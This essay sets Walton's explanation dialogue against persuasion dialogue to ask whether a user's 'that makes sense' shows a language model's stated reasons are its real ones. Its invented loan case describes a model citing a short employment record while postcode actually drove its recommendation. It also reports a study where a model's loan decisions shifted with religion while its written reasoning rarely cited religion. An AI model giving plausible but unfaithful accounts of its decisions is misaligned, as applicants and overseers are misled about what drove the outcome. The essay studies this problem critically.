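# Explanation dialogue and persuasion dialogue: does accepting a model's stated reasons show that they are its actual reasons?

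## The question and the terms it needs

In an explanation dialogue, one party asks why or how something is so and the other tries to make it understandable. In a persuasion dialogue, two parties disagree about a claim and each tries to win the other over. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied argument as a form of conversation, kept the two apart because the first aims at understanding and the second at acceptance of a disputed claim. The distinction matters for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and a growing number of automated decisions, because they will give reasons for almost any answer on request. These reasons often sound sensible, and the person who asked often accepts them, but the reasons may have had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

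### An invented loan case

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a language model to screen personal loan applications. The model recommends declining one application. The applicant's adviser asks why, and the model replies that the applicant has a short employment record. The adviser says, "That makes sense," and the conversation ends.

In fact, the recommendation depended on the postcode. The model would have recommended approval if the applicant had lived two streets away, in the next postcode, with the same eight months in the job. Two more years of employment would not have changed the recommendation. The adviser cannot tell this from the reply.

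The model is the explainer here, and the adviser, who asked for the explanation, is the explainee. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, adopts a definition that splits the content of an explanation in two. The explanandum is what needs explaining, which a why-question takes for granted. Here it is the fact that the model recommended declining the loan. The explanans is what the explainer offers in answer, which here is the short employment record. A model's rationale is the reasons it gives for its own answer or action, so in the loan case the explanans and the rationale are the same statement.

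The adviser's "that makes sense" is both an acceptance, which signals that the explanation is satisfactory, and a commitment. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, describes commitments as the things a party has gone on record as saying or accepting in a dialogue. He contrasts them with beliefs, which are often private and can be hard for people to identify even in themselves. Commitments lead to other commitments. In Walton's example, someone who orders a hamburger in a diner is committed to paying for it without having said so. Similarly, the adviser, having accepted the employment record as the reason, is committed to something close to "a longer record might have changed the recommendation". The adviser may not believe this, and may have accepted the explanation only to end the call and get through the remaining files.

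The model is also committed to its rationale. A reader can tell from the transcript what both parties have committed themselves to, but not what produced the recommendation.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers who study explanations of language models distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the same distinction and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The rationale about employment comes from an invented case whose facts are stipulated, so we know that it is plausible and unfaithful.

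Either property can be present without the other, which leaves four combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The model cites the short employment record, and the record did drive the recommendation. | The loan case as told: the model cites the employment record, and the postcode drove the recommendation. |
| **Implausible** | The model cites the postcode, and the postcode did drive the recommendation. The adviser finds this absurd. | The model cites the number of letters in the applicant's surname, and the postcode drove the recommendation. |

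The upper-right combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is troublesome because it gives people no reason to check it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which a physician finds medically plausible and accepts. The model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or the day of the week of the appointment. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

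The pattern in these thought experiments also appears in real models' loan decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven language models synthetic loan applications, along with hiring and university admissions files. They changed one attribute at a time, then checked whether the decisions shifted systematically and whether the model's written reasoning cited that attribute as a reason. In one pair of loan applications, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor, and an adviser who saw only one of them would have had little to object to.

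The study by Arcuschin and colleagues differs from the invented case in ways that matter. They do not report postcode among the factors they found, and they examined reasoning that came with the decision, whereas the adviser asked for reasons afterwards. The effect was also small. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, so for most applicants the sentence about religion changed nothing. But where the decision did flip, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. The other responses left out a factor that had affected the decision.

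The lower left of the table is less familiar, but lending law provides an example. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must give its specific reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness; the comment's example is the age of the applicant's car. The reasons must therefore be faithful, and being plausible does not excuse them from this requirement. If a US lender followed the model's recommendation and copied "short employment record" into its letter, the letter would appear to fall short of the standard, however reasonable the applicant found it.

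Agarwal and colleagues offer a different example of a faithful explanation that is not plausible. A student asks a model for the value of 5!, and a faithful account would describe whatever the model does internally, which might be plain recall from memory. The student would find 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 more useful. The faithful account seems more unhelpful than unconvincing, since a student could easily believe that the model had memorised the answer. But the example does show that people want explanations for different purposes. How the model got its answer hardly matters to the student, who wants to know how factorials work. It matters a good deal to the adviser, who wants to know why this application failed, presumably to tell the applicant what to do next.

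### Explaining and arguing

Walton's distinction belongs to a larger classification of conversations, which he and Erik Krabbe set out in a 1995 book, *Commitment in Dialogue*, and which he summarised in a later chapter, *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*. It has six types, each with a starting situation and a goal. Persuasion starts from a conflict of opinions and aims to resolve or clarify the issue. Inquiry starts from a need for proof and aims to prove or disprove a hypothesis. Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and aims for a settlement both sides can live with. Information-seeking starts from a lack of information and aims for an exchange of it. Deliberation starts from a practical choice and aims for a decision about what to do. Eristic dialogue, or quarrel, starts from personal conflict and at best reveals the deeper basis of that conflict.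 The chapter adds a seventh type, discovery, which starts from a need to explain some facts and ends with choosing a hypothesis worth testing. These are idealised models, and real conversations do not always match them.

Explanation dialogue is on neither list. Walton treated it formally in *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (2011). It starts when one party accepts something as a fact but does not understand it, and its goal is to transfer that understanding from the party who has it. Discovery dialogue is similar, but it starts before the explanation has been found, whereas the explainer in an explanation dialogue supposedly has it already.

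Walton offers a test for telling explanations from arguments, meant for students of logic, who tend to treat everything as an argument. Reasons given for a statement are an explanation if the statement is an accepted fact, and an argument if it is in doubt. His example is that cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with enzymes that gradually break the grass down. Everyone knows that cows can digest grass, so the part about enzymes explains how they do it. The same words would be an argument if they were offered to somebody who doubted that an animal could live on grass at all.

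Walton acknowledges that no criterion, including this test, will sort every real case mechanically. Words such as "therefore" and "thus" appear in both explanations and arguments, and some passages give too little context to tell which they are. The distinction depends on how the speakers are using the statements in their conversation. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, also use the context of the dialogue to tell the two apart. They worry that a critic who confuses them may condemn as a fallacy something that is not one.

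The loan case shows how easily explanation and argument can be confused. Both parties accept that the model recommended declining, so by Walton's test "the applicant has a short employment record" is an explanation of that recommendation. Whether the lender *ought* to decline is open to doubt, so the same words are an argument when they are used to support declining. The adviser's reply could mean either "now I see what led to the recommendation" or "yes, that is a fair ground for turning someone down".

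Miller calls an explanation of why a decision is good a "justification". It does not necessarily aim to describe the process that produced the decision. A short employment record, for example, may well justify caution about a loan. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that the person asking for an explanation wants to understand how the decision came about, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. But Miller points out that a system's designers may want its explanations to build trust, in which case a convincing explanation could serve them better than the true cause.

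The loan case contains a third statement, that the employment record led the model to its recommendation. Walton's test does not cover this statement. The test concerns the status of the explanandum, which is true, but the link between the explanandum and the explanans is a separate claim. In the loan case that claim is false, and neither party has disputed it.

### What a "yes" might show

If the adviser means "that makes sense" as a response to an explanation, the remark might show that the adviser is satisfied, that the adviser understands, or that the rationale is faithful.

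Satisfaction is a state of the explainee, who is no longer puzzled or at least no longer wants to ask more. Walton is wary of inferring anything further from it, warning that a person's confidence of having understood can be highly misleading. He also notes that the philosopher J. D. Trout had linked bias to explanations that merely feel right.

Understanding requires more of the adviser. An adviser who understands the rationale can use it, for example to say roughly how long a record would have been enough, or to identify which of two other clients would run into the same trouble. In Walton's 2011 system, an explanation succeeds when one party has transferred understanding to the other. The parties test this by shifting into an examination dialogue, an exchange of probing questions. The test would have little point if saying "I see" were enough to show understanding.

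Whether a rationale is faithful depends on its relation to the model, not on the adviser's state of mind. An adviser might fully understand the rationale and therefore tell the applicant to stay in the job for another two years and reapply. If the applicant does this from the same address, the model may again recommend declining, even though the adviser reasoned correctly from the rationale. The adviser might also have objected to a faithful rationale that cited the postcode, asked for a proper reason and left dissatisfied.

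The question is whether the explainee's satisfaction can certify that the rationale is faithful. Certifying means more than making faithfulness somewhat more likely. It means that someone who knew only that the adviser had said "that makes sense" could rely on the employment record as the actual reason without checking further. Jacovi and Goldberg give one reason for doubt, which is that people who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations would not have needed the explanations. However, they were writing about how researchers should evaluate explanation methods, and an adviser in conversation can ask another question before saying yes, while a person rating a finished explanation cannot.

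## How an explanation dialogue ends

The adviser in the loan case could have asked another question, but did not have to. A dialogue's stopping rule determines when it is over, and so whether it may end at "that makes sense". Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal models of explanation dialogue that include such rules, and some of these models also define a successful explanation. The models differ considerably in what they require of the explainee, but none gives the adviser a way to find out about the postcode.

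### Walton's conditions for success

Walton's 2004 paper gives eleven conditions for a successful explanation, in three groups. The dialogue conditions require that the parties are having a cooperative conversation, that the explainee asks something like a why-question or a how-question, and that both parties take the explanandum for granted. The understanding conditions require the explainer to have "some kind of special knowledge, understanding or information" about the explanandum that the explainee lacks, and a sense of what the explainee already understands and expects. An expert must also use language that a non-expert can follow. The success conditions require the answer to contain a chain of reasoning that leads to the explanandum. The explainee must understand each premise and each step, and come away understanding what was puzzling before. An exchange that meets only some of the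 eleven conditions is an attempt at an explanation.

The loan conversation meets nearly all of the success conditions. An adviser can easily follow the reasoning that a short employment record makes income less certain, that less certain income makes default more likely, and that a lender's model would recommend declining a risky application. The conditions do not require the premises to be true, or the chain of reasoning to be the one that produced the recommendation. Requiring true premises would not have helped much here, because the applicant has spent only eight months in the job.

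The conversation is most likely to fail the condition about special knowledge. If the model does not know why it recommended declining, it has no understanding to transfer, and the explanation fails whatever the adviser says about it. Whether language models have such self-knowledge is a separate question, but the adviser cannot check whether this model has it, and would feel just as satisfied if it did not.

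Walton's main example makes this easy to overlook. Arlene, who has used the office photocopier many times, explains to Bob, a newcomer, how to work it. If she is wrong about how to make double-sided copies of single-sided originals, Bob will find out when he tries it. The adviser could run a similar test only by resubmitting the application with a different postcode, which is not part of the conversation.

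Walton's theory also draws on research into expert systems, programs that reached conclusions by applying rules supplied by human experts. Such a program could give a "trace explanation", which lists the inferences that led to its conclusion. Walton notes that a trace may not help a user understand the conclusion if the user lacks the program's knowledge. He thinks that a "deep explanation", which the program fits to what the user knows, comes closest to the purpose of explaining. An expert system had the trace whichever explanation it gave, so the choice between them was largely about presentation. A language model can fit its rationale to the adviser just as well without having any such record of its inferences.

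The dialogue continues only as long as the explainee reports a gap in understanding. Walton describes EDGE, a program by the computer scientist Alison Cawsey that gave users a "what?" button to click when they were confused. The program then inferred a likely cause of the confusion and explained again. A user who feels no confusion has no reason to click the button, even if the explanation is wrong.

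Walton based understanding on commitment to answer critics who thought understanding too subjective to support a theory of explanation, since commitments are public. In his theory, the statements a party is committed to at a given point serve as the model of what that party understands. The adviser is committed to the employment record as the reason, so this is how the adviser understands the recommendation. The theory does not require the commitment to be true. The philosopher Peter Achinstein had instead treated understanding as a kind of knowledge, which rules out false explanations because nobody can know something false.

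The standard of success varies with the setting. Walton says that the same explanation can succeed in everyday conversation and fail in a scientific field, which has its own accepted findings to build on. A lending regulator might similarly reject a reply that satisfied the adviser. But the stricter standard would have to come from the regulator's rules, because the eleven conditions do not provide it.

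### A protocol with a success test

Walton did not try to say how to judge, in a particular case, whether the explainer had transferred understanding. The computer scientists Arioua and Croitoru (2015) offer a way to do this in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*. They turned a later version of Walton's system into a protocol precise enough to program.

The explainer opens with ASSERT, which reports something that both parties accept as fact. The explainee replies with EXPLAIN, a request for an explanation. The explainer then makes an ATTEMPT, which offers an explanation, or declares INABILITY. After an ATTEMPT, the explainee can respond with POSITIVE, meaning "I understand", or with NEGATIVE, which can apply to one statement in the explanation or to all of it. An explainee who does not understand a statement can ask for an explanation of it.

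These moves update two lists, which Arioua and Croitoru call stores. One holds the explainer's commitments, and the other holds what the explainee has not yet understood. EXPLAIN puts a statement on the not-understood list and POSITIVE takes it off. A dialogue succeeds if the not-understood list is empty at the end. The loan case takes four moves.

| Move | In the loan case | Not yet understood | Explainer's commitments |
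|---|---|---|---|
| ASSERT | The model recommends declining. | Nothing | The recommendation |
| EXPLAIN | The adviser asks why. | The recommendation | The recommendation |
| ATTEMPT | The model cites the short employment record. | The recommendation | The recommendation, the short record |
| POSITIVE | The adviser says, "That makes sense." | Nothing | The recommendation, the short record |

The dialogue ends there, because the adviser has declared that the topic is understood, and the empty list makes it a success.

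The protocol has a rule against this, but the rule depends on the explainer's honesty. Each party has what Arioua and Croitoru call an explanatory model, in effect a private stock of explanations that specifies which sets of statements explain which other statements. An ATTEMPT is legal only if the explanation is in the explainer's own stock, and an explainer who has none must declare INABILITY. If the language model's stock contained only the postcode, its reply about employment was illegal, but the transcript would look the same. The adviser has no move for asking whether an explanation came from the explainer's stock, and the protocol has no referee who could inspect it.

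Even honesty would not ensure that the stated reasons are the actual ones. Arioua and Croitoru leave open what makes one thing an explanation of another, because theorists disagree about it, so the stock can contain anything the explainer treats as an explanation. An explainer who sincerely but mistakenly believed that the employment record drove the recommendation could make a legal ATTEMPT.

The protocol does let the explainee object after an ATTEMPT, by shifting the dialogue into an argument about one of the statements in the explanans. In Arioua and Croitoru's example, an explanation of why coal is black leads to an argument about whether the earth is more than a million years old. The adviser could use this shift to dispute that the applicant has a short employment record, but would lose because the application form shows only eight months. The adviser could not use it to dispute the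 false claim that the short record led to the recommendation, because that claim is not one of the statements in the explanans.

Another oddity is that if the explainer wins the argument, the protocol removes the disputed statement from the not-understood list, although the explainer has only shown that the statement is true. This conflates proving a statement with making it understood, two aims that Walton wanted to keep separate.

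An explainee who has declared understanding cannot take it back. Arioua and Croitoru justify this rule by assuming that the explainee is prudent and declares understanding only when sure of it. They concede that people can have an illusion of understanding and might deserve a second chance, but set this aside for simplicity. In the loan case, suppose the adviser's next client has also spent eight months in the job, lives two streets away in the next postcode, and gets a recommendation for approval. The adviser would then have good reason to doubt the earlier explanation, but the dialogue ended when they said "that makes sense".

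Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that, with their success test, "we cannot be sure whether the understanding has really taken place." They present the empty list as one way to quantify success and mention Walton's examination dialogue as an alternative. They question whether the explainee has understood the explanation, but they do not discuss whether it is the right one, which they assume in the rule about ATTEMPT.

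### How people close explanations

Both of these systems describe ideal conversations, whereas Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied real ones in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and supreme court transcripts. They labelled the parts of each by hand, with labels such as why-question, explanation and acknowledgement, and built a protocol from the sequences they found.

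Their protocol lets an explanation dialogue end when the explainee affirms the explanation or when the explainer gives an explanation that nobody follows up. Five of the six kinds of dialogue they studied ended most often with an explanation, although the explainee had sometimes acknowledged an earlier one. Under these rules, the dialogue would also have ended properly if the adviser had hung up after the model's reply without saying "that makes sense".

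The protocol also has no examination stage. Madumal and colleagues compare it with Walton's model and explain that their counterpart to his examination is the explainee affirming that they have understood. They also left out commitments, because they could not observe them in the transcripts. This may accurately describe how people talk, but a protocol that copies ordinary conversation also copies people's habit of accepting what they are told without checking it. That habit developed among people who could often find out later if an explanation was wrong.

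To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. A program predicted each opponent's plans from their moves and where they looked on the screen. A hidden human operator put the predictions into words and added reasons, for example that the opponent had repeatedly looked at a certain path. The players believed they were talking to the program, and could question or dispute what it told them. One player replied to a prediction with "No. He is going to El Paso," and the operator agreed that the opponent was now looking at El Paso.

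Of the 101 resulting dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five failed because some moves overlapped, as when a player began an argument while a question was still open. The operator was following the protocol, so only the player's side could easily depart from it, which makes the figure less impressive. The figure also reflects only the order of the moves. The stated reasons probably had something to do with the predictions, since the program did use the opponent's gaze, but an invented reason would have fitted the protocol just as well at the same point in the conversation.

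People sometimes go further than saying yes. Lohmer, a linguist at Bielefeld University, studied how 22 pairs of people ended explanations of the board game Quarto. She found that closing an explanation takes both people. The explainee, who knew less about the game, was usually the first to signal that the explanation could end, but the explainer could go back to explaining instead of agreeing. In one conversation, the explainee claimed to be able to picture the game quite well, had no questions, and complimented the explainer on a very good explanation, then went through the main rules with some help from the explainer.

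Restating the rules is much better evidence of understanding than a compliment, because the explainer knows the rules and can correct a mistake. The adviser could likewise say, "So eight months is too short, but a couple of years would be fine," but would only be correctly restating an unfaithful rationale.

### Tutors who take yes for an answer

In tutoring, researchers can check a student's "yes" against exam results. In *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates on research methods. About 35% of the tutors' questions were of the type "Do you understand?" The students answered yes to 57% of these and no to 7%, and left the rest unanswered. Person and colleagues observe that tutors frequently accept a yes as accurate and move on to the next topic.

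The proportion of yes answers was almost unrelated to the students' exam scores (correlation 0.07). The proportion of no answers rose with exam scores (correlation 0.42), so better students were more likely to say they did not understand. Person and colleagues suggest that better students are more aware of what they do not know, and that students may say yes out of politeness, since a no could sound like criticism of the tutor. The students' answers to questions about the material were much more informative. Students who gave a larger share of vague, wrong or missing answers tended to do worse in the exams (correlation −0.52).

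These correlations come from only 27 students, and only a tenth of the exam questions covered material from the tutoring sessions. The exam scores therefore reflect a student's general ability more than whether the student had followed a particular explanation. The study supports only the limited conclusion that tutors could not pick out the stronger students by counting how often they said yes. Unlike the adviser, the tutors also knew the material. They could ask what a t-test was and recognise a wrong answer, whereas nobody in the loan conversation could judge whether the model's rationale was right or wrong.

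### Classifying what explainees say

Researchers who want to measure explanation quality automatically also have to decide what counts as success. Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, collected 399 dialogues from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Three hired annotators labelled the turns in each dialogue and rated the explainee's satisfaction over the whole dialogue from 1 (no visible understanding) to 5 (clearly visible understanding).

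The annotators had little direct evidence of understanding. Out of 3,457 turns, they labelled 45 as signalling understanding and 17 as testing it. Tests made up 0.5% of turns, compared with 3.6% in a similar set of dialogues with expert explainers. More than half of the tests were in dialogues that scored 1. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers may test understanding only after an explanation has gone badly. They also acknowledge that their scores rely on the annotators' guesses about the explainee and may not always reflect real understanding. The scale also treats satisfaction and understanding as the same thing.

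Zaninello, Bodlović and colleagues (2025), in *I understand, but*, separate them more carefully. Their scheme for labelling explainees' reactions distinguishes *asserting* understanding from *demonstrating* it. In their example, a doctor explains that a patient's persistent cough is caused by cancer. An explainee who replies "I understand" only asserts understanding, while one who adds "So he should start chemotherapy immediately" demonstrates it by drawing a consequence. The explainee can also give a qualified yes ("I understand, but what stage is it?") or accept that cancer would explain the cough and still ask whether another diagnosis is possible.

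This improves on a scheme with a single label for understanding. The adviser's "that makes sense" would fall into the weakest positive category, and a tutor or a researcher could see that the adviser had not demonstrated any understanding. The scheme also has eight types of critical question, including one about causal accuracy, meaning whether the proposed cause accounts for what happened. An adviser who asked "Would the model have declined someone with the same record in a different postcode?" would be asking a question of that type, and it bears on whether the model's stated reasons are its actual ones. But the label records only that the adviser asked. The answer would come from the same model, and the adviser would have to decide whether to accept that too.

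Zaninello and colleagues tested whether their labels helped language models predict the quality scores from the Reddit dialogues. The labels did help, and the typical error of one model, Gemma, fell from 1.61 points to 1.38. Annotators had based those scores on how satisfied the explainees seemed, so the labels helped to predict apparent satisfaction. The result does not show whether an explanation is more likely to be correct when the explainee demonstrates understanding.

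### Whether understanding requires truth

Even if explainees were better at this, and the adviser's "that makes sense" reliably indicated understanding, it would still be unclear what this implied about the rationale, because philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand a thing through a false account of it. Those who think understanding requires truth call it "factive".

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, is the best-known critic of this requirement. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) argues that it is too strict, because it fits neither the way people talk about understanding nor the way science works. Scientists rely on models and idealisations that are, strictly speaking, false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they had no size and did not attract each other, yet learning it helps someone understand real gases better. In *An Anatomy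 of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) distinguishes understanding a single proposition from understanding a whole subject, and argues that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. Carter and Gordon describe a more permissive view, on which a person could understand a subject without having any true beliefs about it, and they find a tacit commitment to this view in Linda Zagzebski's work.

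If understanding does not require truth, the adviser may well understand the recommendation through the story about employment, and "that makes sense" may be good evidence of this. But it would not be evidence that the rationale is faithful, because an explainee who can understand through a false explanation can say "I understand" just as sincerely when the rationale is unfaithful.

On the other side, Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, defends the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm notes that philosophers of science have rarely doubted this, but epistemologists such as Elgin, Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig have rejected it. If Grimm is right, understanding requires truth, because knowledge does. Kvanvig agrees that understanding requires truth but denies that it is knowledge, because someone who reaches a correct account by luck can understand without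 knowing. Ross (2023), in *The truth about better understanding?*, replies to Elgin that a strictly factive theory can make sense of both the use of idealisations and how false theories have contributed to scientific progress.

If understanding does require truth, the adviser does not understand why the model recommended declining, even if they sincerely say "that makes sense". In that case, acceptance cannot establish understanding by itself, because we would first have to know that the rationale is faithful, which is what the acceptance was supposed to show.

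Whichever side is right, then, acceptance doesn't show that the stated reasons are the actual ones. But the factive side seems more plausible in a case like this one. Elgin's strongest examples concern whole subjects such as the behaviour of gases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats understanding *why* something is so as a separate question. An idealisation is also useful because it gets something important approximately right. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts roughly how the pressure of a real gas will change. The employment story doesn't approximate the actual reason, the postcode, and it wrongly predicts that two more years in the job would have changed the recommendation. Elgin also wants understanding to be sensitive to the facts, though not strictly bound by them, and the adviser's account seems unlikely to pass even that looser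 test.

Defining understanding as an ability leads to a similar result. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* compares accounts by J. D. Trout and Henk de Regt, and places both on a spectrum where people's abilities, such as answering questions and making predictions, show whether they understand. It classes Trout's account as objective and de Regt's as pragmatic and flexible about context. The adviser could answer questions about the rationale, but would do badly at predicting which clients the model will turn down.

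Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people cannot tell from the inside when they have really understood. He says they accept an explanation when it "feels right", and that this feeling is just a kind of confidence. He attributes it partly to two well-documented biases: overconfidence, and hindsight, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. He thinks alchemists surely had the feeling, and suggests that the ancient physician Galen had it too when he attributed melancholy to black bile. Ptolemy was confident that the earth had to lie at the centre of the universe, reasoning that otherwise the length of daylight would not vary as it does.

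Trout adds that the feeling can be so comforting that people stop seeking an explanation once they have it. If so, people have their own stopping rule, whatever the formal protocol. An adviser who could ask as many questions as they liked would still tend to stop at the first answer that felt right.

A feeling of understanding does sometimes accompany good explanations. Trout gives the examples of Darwin, who found natural selection deeply satisfactory as an explanation, and the physicist Jean Perrin, who was almost certain that molecules exist. But Perrin had better grounds than a feeling, because measurements by several very different methods agreed. Trout concludes that the feeling is a valid cue to genuine understanding only if the explanation is true or accurate. The adviser has one reply from one model, and could not tell whether to trust the feeling without already knowing whether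 the employment record or the postcode had made the difference.

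## How a persuasion dialogue ends, and when a question about reasons becomes one

An adviser who distrusts the feeling of understanding could ask the model how anyone knows that the employment record was the reason. That question would turn the explanation into a dispute, because the adviser would be doubting the model's account of its recommendation and the model would have to defend it. Disputes of this kind end when one side concedes, and someone who reads the transcript later can easily mistake the end of an explanation for the end of a dispute.

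### Winning and losing

In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken reviews the formal systems that philosophers and computer scientists have designed for persuasion. In these systems, a party can *claim* a statement, ask *why* it is true, give reasons for it (a *since* move), *concede* something the other party has said, or *retract* something they have said. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitments, and retracting removes it. Giving reasons commits the speaker at least to those reasons. Asking why creates no commitments.

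In Prakken's main example, Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he says it has an airbag. She concedes that it does but claims that the car is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers say so, but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then brings up the car's very high top speed, and Paul admits he was wrong to call it safe.

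Olga conceded that the car had an airbag without conceding that the car was safe. Similarly, the adviser could concede that the applicant has a short employment record, and even that short records worry lenders, without conceding that this record led to the recommendation.

The proponent of a claim is anyone who holds it, and an opponent is anyone who doubts it. The adviser could therefore be an opponent of the model's account without suspecting the postcode or having any other theory. A party can win only if they have not changed their point of view, so in a dispute between two people one side's win is the other's loss.

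In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the parties' points of view and commitments fully determine who wins. The proponent wins if every party is committed to the claim, and the opponent wins if no party is. The dialogue ends as soon as either condition holds. Olga therefore wins when Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe, whether or not it is safe.

Paul may not even have changed his mind. In Prakken's account, as in Walton's, commitments need not match beliefs, so Paul might still think the car is safe and have given up because Olga never would. Prakken remarks that participants in a system he designed can lie, and can avoid losing just by continuing to attack.

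Some designers have tried to make the rules require sincerity. In a 2003 system by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, players may only assert what they can support from their own beliefs and from what either player has already said. They must also concede any claim they can support in this way, unless they have a good enough argument against it. Prakken shows that this can make players give in too easily. Once one player has made a claim, the other may reason from it, so a player with no information about it has to concede immediately, however sceptical they are meant to be. In one of his examples, a player has to concede a claim despite disbelieving the other player's only ground for it, because the other player never has to state that ground. Prakken suggests that players should reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or take into account how reliable the source is.

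The adviser is much like the player with no information, since all they know about how the model reached its recommendation comes from the model's own account. Conceding on that basis would add no evidence that the account is correct.

Prakken contrasts pure persuasion with conflict resolution, in which the parties' commitments do not fully determine the outcome. His example is a criminal trial, where a court can convict a suspect who maintains their innocence throughout. In a dispute about a model's reasons, experiments on the model could take the place of the court. Experimenters might make mistakes, as courts do, but their conclusions can depend on something other than whether one party conceded.

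### One system for explaining and arguing

Bex and Walton put arguing and explaining into a single system with ten kinds of move and sixteen rules. Five moves are for arguing and closely match Prakken's. The other five are for explaining and are much like those in Arioua and Croitoru's protocol: a request, an explanation, an admission of inability, and a positive or negative response. The rules keep the two sets apart.

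| | Explaining | Arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements it applies to | Those both parties are committed to | Those the speaker is committed to and the other party is not |
| How the other party asks for it | Explanation request | Challenge |
| How the other party signals success | Positive response: they understand | Concession: they admit that the statement is true |
| What success adds to the other party's commitments | Nothing | The statement |

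The last two rows matter most here. Bex and Walton point out that an explanation concerns whether a player understands a statement, not whether the player is convinced of it, so under their rules a positive response has no effect on commitments. This separates understanding from commitment more strictly than Walton's 2004 theory, in which an explainee's commitments stand in for their understanding. It is also stricter than ordinary speech, where someone who says "that makes sense" may be reporting that they follow, conceding that the statement is true, or both.

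The explainer, however, becomes committed to any explanation they give. As soon as the model cites the employment record, it is committed to an account that the adviser is not. Bex and Walton allow arguing under those conditions, so the model and the adviser already have something to argue about.

But the adviser will find it hard to start the argument. A player must answer an explanation with a positive or a negative response, and may challenge a statement only after the other player has claimed it or argued for it. A negative response means "I don't understand", but the adviser understands the explanation and only wonders whether it is true. If the model does not restate its account as a claim, the adviser has to claim or argue that the employment record was *not* the reason. The model could then challenge the adviser, who has no evidence either way. Bex and Walton's diagram of the process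 lets a dissatisfied explainee probe further in an examination, but their sixteen rules include no move for simply doubting an explanation.

Another rule fits the loan case badly. Bex and Walton assume that people understand events through scripts, which are stored outlines of how familiar situations usually go. A man who orders a hamburger and then offers the waiter his trousers makes no sense under the usual restaurant script, but he does once we learn that the waiter has spilled hot soup on him. Under the rule, players may request an explanation only if they have no script that would supply one. An experienced adviser surely has a script in which a lender turns down someone with eight months in the job, so the rule would appear to forbid the adviser's question. But the adviser can think of several ways a lender could come to decline such an application, and is asking which of them happened.

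### From explaining the recommendation to defending the explanation

*Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning* (Mayes, 2010) includes a dialogue that shows how an explanation can itself be disputed. Serge tells Fran that he failed the final exam, and says it was because he had slept only three hours. Fran asks how he knows that was the reason, since he might not have studied enough. Serge replies that he never does well on anything when he hasn't slept.

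Fran and Serge both accept that he failed the exam, but Fran doubts that lack of sleep was the cause. Serge's remark about never doing well is an argument that it was. Mayes calls this a causal argument and analyses it separately from the explanation it supports. The explanation uses the lack of sleep to account for the failure, while the argument concludes that the lack of sleep caused it.

The loan case has the same structure. Both parties accept that the model recommended declining. The causal claim, that it did so *because of* the short employment record, is a separate claim. Once the adviser asks how anyone knows that the reason wasn't something else, the model is in Serge's position, arguing for its own account of itself rather than explaining a recommendation.

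The model could argue for this account in several ways, but some of them would support a different claim. For example, it could show that the employment record really is short. Mayes has a parallel case, in which a writer says that a president will not admit a mistake because he is proud, and then gives evidence of his pride. The evidence shows at most that the president is proud, not that pride stops him from admitting the mistake. Likewise, the application form shows only that the applicant has spent eight months in the job.

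The model could also spell out the steps from a short record, through uncertain income, to a refusal. This would give the adviser more detail about the explanation they doubted, but no evidence for it. Mayes describes a similar reply as "an explanation trying to do an argument's work". In his example, someone claims that minimum wage laws cause unemployment and, when asked how they know, replies that employers respond to such laws by firing workers.

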